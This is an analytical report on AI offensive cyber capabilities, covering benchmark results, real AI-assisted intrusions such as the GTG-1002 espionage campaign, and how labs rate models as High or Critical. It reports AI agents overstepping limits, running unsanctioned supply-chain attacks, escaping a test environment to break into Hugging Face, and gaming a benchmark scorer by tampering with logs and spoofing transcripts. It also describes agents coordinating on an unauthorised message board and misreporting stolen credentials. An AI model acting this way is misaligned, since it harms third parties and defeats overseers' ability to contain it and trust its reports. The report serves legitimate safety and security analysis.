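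Nobody responded to alerts during the runs. A security team might have cut off a compromised machine in the first hour or noticed nothing for a week. Detection took a median of 14 days in Mandiant's cases, so an attack lasting 15 hours would usually end long before the victim noticed, if the model was no more conspicuous than ordinary attackers. Zero Energy provides no evidence about how conspicuous the model was. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

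Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. That seems reasonable, because many real networks are less well protected than Zero Energy, and many have nobody monitoring them at night.

The same models still fail against many individual targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Astra solved more of these challenges than Sol, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. A network may be easier to take over than a single hardened product because an attacker has many more places to look for a mistake.

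### Which stages cost attackers most

GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 is a small sum, but how much an attacker saves depends on what it would cost to have people do the same work. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) build Google DeepMind's approach around this comparison. They divide an attack into seven stages, identify which are expensive for people, and test whether AI could make those cheaper. They based their choice of representative attack types on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

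Ten of Google's offensive-security experts estimated the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill did the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the estimated days of work into money at $500,000 a year and called a stage of an attack a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

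| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 of 13 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malware or exploit | 9 of 13 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 of 13 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to make it run | 4 of 13 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 of 13 | 3.2% |
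| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 of 13 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 of 13 | 17.6% |

By these estimates, an AI that made exploitation free would cut the cost of an average attack by about 10%, while one that halved the cost of weaponization would cut it by 18%. The figures are rough, because only one or two experts estimated the cost of each attack, and one espionage campaign, SolarWinds, raised the last stage's share of the cost from 11.0% to 17.6%. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, which probably needed more preparation than an ordinary theft of customer records.

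Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges related to the bottlenecks, with up to 30 commands for each, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection and identification, 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploitation. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, but argued that evaluators had neglected evasion and persistence, where AI showed promise.

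The 40% is weak support for that argument. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model may have done better at evasion because those challenges needed fewer long sequences of error-free commands. If so, the score reflects the form of the challenges as much as any skill at evasion. They also place evasion and persistence mainly in the installation and command-and-control stages, which together make up under 10% of the average cost. Those stages still matter, because an intruder whom the defenders notice may lose everything already spent on the earlier ones.

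Gemini 2.0 Flash is long out of date, but the framework is still useful for interpreting newer results. An expert paid $500,000 for a year of about 2,000 hours would cost $5,000 for the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones. That is roughly 30 times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the harder range. The comparison is loose because the ranges differ, and it covers only the part of an attack inside the network. The attacker still has to choose a victim and get in, and those steps could make up most of the total cost as the rest gets cheaper.

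### Attacks that nobody requested

On Zero Energy, AISI told the models to attack and removed the safeguards that would normally make them refuse, so the results measure ability. Measuring whether a model is inclined to attack without being asked requires a different test.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before OpenAI released it, and published the results on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people use, in order to reach them through it. Astra's targets were outside its task, and AISI reports that it carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*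 (2026).

Those rates combine inclination with ability, because the model has to start the attack and then succeed at it. If two models each started an attack in 30% of runs, but one finished 20% of its attacks and the other 97%, their rates would be 6% and 29% despite equal inclination. Judging by Zero Energy, Astra is clearly the more capable attacker, so some of the gap may come from skill. To separate inclination from ability, a tester would count every attempt, successful or not, and measure how often each model succeeds when asked to carry out the attack.

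AISI's figures on cheating come closer to measuring inclination because they count attempts. AISI defines cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach a task's goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on AISI's security tests and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

OpenAI's own test ranks Astra and Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its products, gave them difficult or impossible tasks, and checked whether they went beyond the targets they were allowed to attack. Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving the conflicting outside findings out of its launch announcement, although they appear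 in the accompanying safety report.

Both results can be correct if Astra's behaviour depends heavily on the situation. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI trained away the particular behaviour it was testing for and left the underlying tendency in place. It notes that Astra's rate of misbehaviour fell to zero in one test, but that in OpenAI's tests of realistic office work Astra still misbehaves about a third to a half as often as Sol. This explanation is plausible but unproven. AISI's simulation may have offered more opportunities to misbehave, or Astra may have completed attacks that Sol started and abandoned. In any case, a score of zero in one setting is a poor guide to what the model will do in another.

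AISI ran the supply-chain attacks inside a simulation. In a separate exercise of 122 runs on a cyber range, some agents reached the live internet and acted against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this as an incident.

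## Real attacks and unauthorised intrusions involving AI

AI agents have broken into real organisations, some on behalf of spies and criminals and others during tests by the companies that built them. The attackers whose methods have become public mostly relied on known weaknesses and stolen passwords. Google believes one group of criminals used AI to find a new vulnerability, but their exploit may never have worked on a victim.

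### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

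Human operators chose the targets, and the group's software divided each attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. The operators got Claude to cooperate by misrepresenting what the work was for. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in, but a person had to approve the break-in itself. People also approved the use of stolen credentials, such as passwords, to reach further machines, and decided which data to take.

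Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching a database and sorting its contents, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, people supplied about 4% of the working time in the first example and 5% in the second, well below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. The company says it looked at the pace, volume and pattern of activity but gives no formula, so it is unclear what the percentage measures. Anthropic can also see only what happens on Claude. If the operators did other work on their own machines, as seems likely, Claude's share of the whole campaign was smaller than its share of the activity Anthropic could see.

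The share of the work done by AI is also a poor guide to who controlled an attack. A person may take only a minute to choose a government agency as a target, but that choice largely determines whether anything the agents steal is valuable.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of its own programming went into connecting these tools to Claude.

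Claude also claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench automatically reject false claims, but GTG-1002's operators had to verify the results themselves. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

If "a handful" means five, the group broke into about one target in six. Nobody has published the group's success rate without AI, so the figure doesn't show whether Claude made its intrusions more successful or only let the same number of people attack more targets at once.

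### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other organisations can use to check for the same attackers. CyberScoop quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" and that defenders could do nothing with the report. Klein, speaking for Anthropic, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical details and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security consultant calls the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shared some of the concerns about transparency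 but credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks.

The lack of published evidence weakens some of Anthropic's claims more than others. Anthropic can see what the operators asked Claude to do and how it responded, so it is well placed to describe Claude's part, though outsiders have to rely on its account. The attribution to China is harder to accept on trust because the report gives no evidence for it.

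It is embarrassing for Anthropic that spies used its product, but the report also serves the company's interests by advertising how capable the product is and urging defenders to adopt AI.

Beaumont's criticism is compatible with Anthropic's account, since Anthropic also says the group used ordinary tools. The break-ins succeeded anyway, presumably because some targets had not set up the existing detections or did not respond to them in time.

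### Getting further without a new vulnerability

Anthropic's report names no zero-day in any product. In its example of a break-in, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider send requests through one of the target's servers, and wrote code to exploit it. The report does not say whether anyone already knew about the flaw. Once inside, Claude moved through the network by stealing credentials from the systems it had reached, trying them on others, and tracking which ones worked where. This method doesn't require a new vulnerability.

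A model can therefore be poor at exploit development and still help an attacker a great deal. Opus 4.7, which is newer than any model GTG-1002 could have used, failed to run its own code by exploiting any of the 41 browser bugs in ExploitBench. The older models GTG-1002 used were presumably no better at this, yet by Anthropic's account they got into major technology companies and government agencies.

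Criminals have used agents in a similar way. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of 2026. Someone who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign to collect other people's credentials. The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of credentials. The agents did the scanning and fixed problems as they arose. On an unrelated server, Google found a system sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, access keys and other secrets.

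### A zero-day that Google attributes to AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. It affected a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. An attacker who already had a valid username and password could use the exploit to skip the second step of a two-step login. Well-known criminal groups working together had planned to use it on many victims at once.

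Google helped the tool's developers fix the flaw and says its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them. The article also calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, a stronger claim than Google makes.

Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its main published evidence is the exploit's code, which contained tutorial-like comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argues that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, a mistaken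 assumption in the program's logic, whereas fuzzers are designed to find crashes. That makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but doesn't show that one did.

Google's report also describes APT45, a state-linked North Korean hacking group, using AI for something closer to reproduction. The group sent thousands of repetitive prompts that had a model analyse known vulnerabilities and check PoCs for them. Google thinks the group could not practically have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. At least one group of attackers therefore uses AI for the kind of work that CyberGym measures. But Google says that attackers, like other people, use language models most often for research and troubleshooting.

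### From a patch to hundreds of victims

In August 2026, attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. Together, the flaws let an outsider run commands on the print server without logging in. According to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*, one campaign began four days after the flaws became public.

NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that GreyNoise, a security company that monitors attack traffic, found the attacker had deployed hundreds of AI agents, using a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex software. The attacker started with an empty workspace and was running code on a real victim's server just under four hours later. The campaign went on to compromise at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries.

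The attacker took credentials from 280 victims, but only 147, about a third of the break-ins, yielded operating system or wider network secrets, which can give access to the rest of a network. GreyNoise's figures don't include the number of failed attempts, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

GreyNoise reports that the attacker compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds once the wider campaign began. That speed is probably weak evidence of what the AI agents contributed, because an ordinary script can send a finished exploit to many servers in that time. The four hours of development are better evidence, and they fit the times that Xiao and colleagues measured in the laboratory. Organisations typically take weeks to patch, so many PaperCut users would still have been exposed on the fourth day.

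TechRadar says the attacker probably also used AI to assemble the list of targets. But listing every reachable server that runs a vulnerable program is much easier than deciding which companies are worth attacking, the kind of decision GTG-1002's operators made themselves.

In November, Google reported a system that apparently needed even less human help than GTG-1002's, which required operators to approve each break-in. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes software called exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on an exposed server. The software compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw that the patch fixed, then drafts an exploit and runs it without human approval. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind.

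Google describes this as automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", using "discovery" more broadly than this report does. Somebody else has already found each bug that exploit_agent attacks, and the patch shows roughly where it is. The bugs are therefore N-days, and the task is much more like the patch experiments by Xiao and colleagues than a search for unreported bugs.

Some press accounts went further than Google's evidence. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack run by AI with no person involved at any stage. The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But as NDTV points out, Google did not say how many organisations the attacker had broken into, or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent had led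 to the stolen data. The attacker could also have obtained the data using password-guessing scripts found on the server. A comment in one of the configuration files calls the system a "pilot".

On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI framework built for authorised security testing, since at least August. Their targets included financial firms, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, does not think the methods are new. He says in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

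### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account in Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, the agents escaped their test environment and used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities to get into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Outsiders could investigate this incident more closely than the attacks by spies and criminals. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They say that OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms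 publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covers OpenAI's own report, published the same day, and points out that the company had still not disclosed everything.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploitation benchmark. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they found a universal way to cheat on it within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with the logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

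The earlier calculation with invented numbers understates the danger of a large number of attempts because it treats them as independent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could share what they found on the message board, so a method that worked for one of them was available to hundreds.

noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, meaning that the record was false. That is a problem for testers as well as investigators, because ExploitGym's AI judges rely on such records, and their verdicts are unreliable if the agent can alter them.

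In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident, accusing the company of having inadequate safeguards and misleading the public. OpenAI denies the accusations and says it has investigated the incident and strengthened its security.

Tests at other organisations have also reached real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models broke into three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise of 122 runs, some, but not all, of the agents reached real targets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. These include faked results and actions against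 users' wishes, so fewer than 44 were break-ins.

These incidents show that agents can break into systems that nobody set up for them to attack. This answers one objection to capture-the-flag challenges and most cyber ranges, which is that their designers know a solution exists. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside a test environment.

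The incidents are weaker evidence about what criminals could do with the same agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, so they did not have to judge which victim would pay or turn stolen data into money. OpenAI supplied the computing power for all 1,200 of them, which an ordinary attacker would have to pay for. The attack lasted several days, but Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which can't show how long the agents would have lasted against a security team trying to remove them.

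### What share of vulnerabilities attackers use

Attackers are known to have used only a small share of published vulnerabilities, under 1% in the database that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy studied. The best-known official list is CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, to which CISA adds an entry only when there is evidence of an attack. The security company VulnCheck keeps a similar list. Both lists leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so they give a minimum count of the vulnerabilities attackers have used.

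If AI leads people to find and publish many more vulnerabilities, attackers may exploit more of them, or most of the new ones may be too minor to be worth exploiting. Google's figures for 2026 fit the first possibility better. Help Net Security reports that disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August, which suggests that the share attackers exploited stayed about the same.

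It is unclear from this coverage whether "exploits" means observed attacks or published exploit code, and published code has become a poor guide to attacks. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online after patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, came out on 21 October. Otto writes that AI had probably produced them, and although most did not work, security teams still had to check each one.

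Zero-day attacks are a better measure, because Google counts only vulnerabilities that attackers actually used.

| Period | Exploited zero-days per month |
|---|---|
| 2025 average | 8 |
| 2026 average | 11 |
| August 2026 | 22 |

Most of the increase may have come in one month. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged only

(8 × 11 − 22) / 7 ≈ 9.4,

which is hardly more than in 2025. A month with 22 would be very unusual if zero-days appeared independently at that rate, so something probably did change in August. But a single group using several zero-days at once could account for much of the jump, and one month is too short to establish a trend.

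The timing fits the spread of better models, but Google's figures don't separate zero-days that attackers found with AI from the rest. Defenders also have better tools than a year ago and may be catching attacks they would once have missed.

The share of known vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can also be misleading. Each minor bug that AI tools find in an obsolete Linux driver lowers this share by adding to the total, even if attackers are breaking into more organisations than before. For a company deciding how many people to employ on patching, the number of exploited vulnerabilities is a better guide than the share.

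### Why nobody knows how many attacks involve AI

Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server exposed, and Anthropic found GTG-1002 because the group was using Anthropic's own service. A more careful attacker who ran an open-weight model on private machines could have avoided both kinds of discovery. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers.

This affects one of Google's more reassuring findings, that AI attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The finding is useful because the UK institute's simulated networks gave no evidence about how conspicuous AI attackers are. But Google is less likely to find stealthy attackers, so the typical AI-assisted attack may be stealthier than the ones in its report. Google expects later tools to be harder to detect.

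Even after investigators detect an attack, they may struggle to prove that AI was involved. AI-generated pictures are sometimes easy to identify. A suspected North Korean group created fake recruiters to approach staff at cryptocurrency companies, and the profile photos contained SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google puts in AI-generated images. Code usually has no watermark, so investigators have to judge it by its style, as Google did with the zero-day in May. Such judgements can be wrong in either direction, because an attacker can remove chatty comments from code a model wrote, and some people write tidy, heavily explained code themselves.

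Company records are better evidence of AI use, but they may identify the wrong person. In several cases Mandiant investigated in 2026, criminals broke into companies' cloud accounts, ran AI models at the victims' expense and resold the access. Some victims were billed more than $100,000 in a day, and the largest total reached $1 million. An AI company that traced an attack to one of these accounts would at first identify the legitimate customer rather than the attacker.

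Counts also depend on what people call an AI attack. The North Korean group used AI to make the photos, and it also changed the settings of coding assistants at companies it had broken into, so that starting the assistant would install malicious software. A total that includes attacks on AI tools can rise even if attackers' own use of AI does not.

Nearly all the published reports come from organisations with something to sell or defend. NDTV notes that Google's November announcement also promoted its security products, which is a reason to read its claims carefully but doesn't make them wrong. OpenAI had the opposite incentive in the Hugging Face case, where a milder account would have suited it better. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

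Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 of Anthropic's group labels under that report and one under the November 2025 report. The earlier report covered a single campaign, and the later one may cover fraud and other misuse as well as break-ins, so the difference does not measure how quickly AI-assisted attacks have grown.

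## How test scores become claims about attack capability

A model can receive OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, without showing that it can carry out an attack campaign, because one of the two routes to the rating requires only finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. The rating alone therefore doesn't prove that a model can steal from a company, but companies and journalists often make claims that go beyond test results in this way. The UK AI Security Institute was more careful with Mythos Preview, limiting its claim to small, weakly defended networks that the model could already reach.

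### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, each with two routes.

| Level | What the model can do | Activities named |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Attack campaign |
| High | Remove bottlenecks by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Discovery and exploit development |
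| Critical | "Identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and do so "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Discovery and exploit development |
| Critical | Plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told only the general goal | Attack campaign |

Neither level's definition mentions reproducing known vulnerabilities, so no CyberGym score meets either one. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. It promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

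OpenAI's definitions do not specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a target "reasonably hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also points out that AI could give human attackers a massive boost before it automates anything, which the word "automating" seems to leave out.

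OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, describes High differently. It says a High model can either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion is much easier than automating one, while the zero-day criterion sounds close to Critical. A model could therefore meet only one of OpenAI's two descriptions of High.

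In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used the old definition in November when it rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains that rating in almost the same words as the 2025 document.

The Google DeepMind framework described earlier instead considers how much AI reduces the cost of each stage of an attack, so a model that never finishes an attack could still cause concern by halving the cost of preparing one. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of exploit development. Cheng and colleagues write that the company worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into primitives and combine them into complete attack chains. The three companies' decisions are therefore hard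 to compare, because each emphasizes a different part of an attacker's work.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution; two months earlier, it had said it would plan as though each new model might reach that level.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names two tests that the company used to assess whether a model is High: an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges, and CVE-Bench, the set of 40 known vulnerabilities in web applications. Neither requires a model to find an unreported vulnerability in a defended product or to run an operation against a company, so they are better for ruling out High than for confirming it. A model that fails them, after testers have tried hard to get the best out of it, is unlikely to be High. A model that passes might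 be High, and given that uncertainty it is sensible to treat it as High.

OpenAI has since retired both tests because the best models score close to the maximum. Its wording has also become less careful. In August it wrote that its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold", which sounds like a finding.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

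OpenAI moved from a precaution to a finding on GPT-6 Astra in less than four weeks. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 18 August, it still described the evidence as preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the threshold.

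The announcement cited Astra's 100% on ExploitBench as an example of the evidence, but the score has little bearing on the definition of Critical, which is about zero-days, because ExploitBench supplies a known bug and its patch. OpenAI also thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had learned about old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the bug it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead. OpenAI then built a second set from 20 V8 vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this set, Astra still ran its own code far more often than Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days in the process.

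Two supervised searches are much better evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities. They could step in for safety and to check results, but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit chain that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that the build Astra had exploited lacked some of the official release's protections, and asked it to adapt the chain to that release, which took another 12 hours. In the other search, Astra found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and used one to gain full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

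The security company Irregular got more mixed results. In its tests of real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", or Astra may have had more time and computing power in OpenAI's tests, where it could run up to 64 copies of itself.

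This evidence shows that Astra can discover and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in some well-defended products with very little help. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in "many" of them. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the rule is slightly easier to satisfy than the rule itself, because it replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". The browser test easily meets the summary's wording, but it meets the rule's wording only if telling the model to try again on the official release doesn't count as intervention.

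The evidence for the attack-campaign route was weaker. Astra succeeded in an average of 59% of attempts on Irregular's longer scenarios. On Irregular's short challenges, it scored 100% in simulated network attacks but 52% in evasion. Astra's later takeovers of the UK institute's Zero Energy network strengthen the evidence, but nobody was defending that network. The Critical rating is reasonable if it rests on discovery and exploitation, but it does not show that Astra can defeat a working security team.

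OpenAI's ratings depend on more than the number of vulnerabilities a model finds. SecurityBrief UK reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI rated only High, had identified more than 400 vulnerabilities linked to privilege escalation in an operating system kernel. According to OpenAI figures reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the newer model exploited 948 Linux vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI may separate High from Critical by how many vulnerabilities a model can exploit unaided, but it has published no numerical threshold.

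### The same models on four tests

If one general ability drives all of this work, models should rank in much the same order on every test. The table compares results from reproduction, exploitation and simulated-network tests. A dash means no comparable figure is available. The CyberGym score for GPT-5.5 comes from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

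| Model | CyberGym | ExploitGym, intended bug (of 898) | ExploitBench, ran chosen code (of 41) | The Last Ones, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 157 | 18 | 3 of 10 (newer version: 6 of 10) |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 120 | 0 | 3 of 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | About 67% | 15 | – | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 12 | 0 | – |
| Opus 4.7 | – | 7 | 0 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | – | 4 | 0 | – |

Mythos Preview is first or joint first on every test, and Opus 4.6 is behind both leaders on all three tests for which it has a score. The general-ability view predicts this consistent order, but only two models have results on all four tests. Even if scores on the tests were unrelated, three tests would rank two models in the same order one time in four by chance.

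The gaps between the models are much less consistent than their order. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are 1.3 percentage points apart on CyberGym, and level on the range if we use the April version of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview completed 18 exploits and GPT-5.5 completed none, a difference nobody could have predicted from their CyberGym scores. GPT-5.5 did complete one exploit there when it ran in OpenAI's own software.

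The models' ranking also changes within ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview on the Linux kernel, by 22 exploits to 12, but trailed on V8, especially with the defences on. The kernel lead is only ten tasks out of 193, so luck may explain part of it. But Wang and colleagues also found 26 targets that only GPT-5.5 exploited, more than a fifth of its successes, so it was the more dangerous model for the maintainers of those programs despite its lower total.

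Differences in set-up also affect the comparison. Cheng and colleagues write that all models in ExploitGym received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions. Nobody has measured how much the file helped. The same model can get very different scores on nominally the same test. GPT-5.5's 120 successes are 13% of the tasks, but Neowin reports the model's ExploitGym score as 25.95%.

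Comparing scores from different dates can make progress look like decline. Neowin reported a score of 39.5% on ExploitGym for GPT-5.5-Cyber, and The Insider later reported 32.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The successor is unlikely to be worse, and the two figures probably come from different versions of the benchmark. By September, OpenAI was using a revised version with 869 tasks, no internet access and no time limit.

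### Four claims and what the evidence supports

On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities during safety testing". eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* repeated the claim but capitalized "Critical", which made it look like an official rating. OpenAI had run preliminary tests of programming and security skills but had not yet decided whether the model met the Critical threshold. An accurate report would have said that OpenAI could not rule out that level. The company's finding three weeks later doesn't make the earlier reports right, because the evidence available in early August could not settle the question.

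Anthropic overstated its own results in May, when Cheng and colleagues concluded that Mythos Preview could "construct full end-to-end exploits on the world's most widely-used software". Their post covered three benchmarks: V8 outside a browser, ExploitGym with the standard defences off, and smart contracts. A full browser exploit must also escape the process sandbox, which the V8 tests did not include. Anthropic says that the model has escaped it elsewhere, but outsiders could not check those exploits. The benchmarks support the narrower claim that Mythos Preview used 18 of 41 known V8 bugs to run its own code when it had the patch and no browser sandbox to escape.

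Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) overstates the same results in one way and understates them in another. It quotes David Brumley, who co-created ExploitBench, as saying that Mythos can exploit a very recent Chrome vulnerability "about 50% of the time". That figure comes from the 21 of 41 bugs that the model exploited at least once in six runs. Its success rate in a single run was probably nearer 30%, and the target was Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, not the whole browser. The article also says that the model had occasional human hints, but software generated those prompts automatically, so the model did more without human help than the article suggests. A fair summary is that Mythos Preview exploited about half of a set of known V8 bugs at least once in six runs, with the patch but no human help.

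"I don't want to oversell anything here," Brumley said, adding that the same models would not necessarily do as well against a web application. Conversely, a model that fails against V8 might still break into a website whose flaws involve no memory errors.

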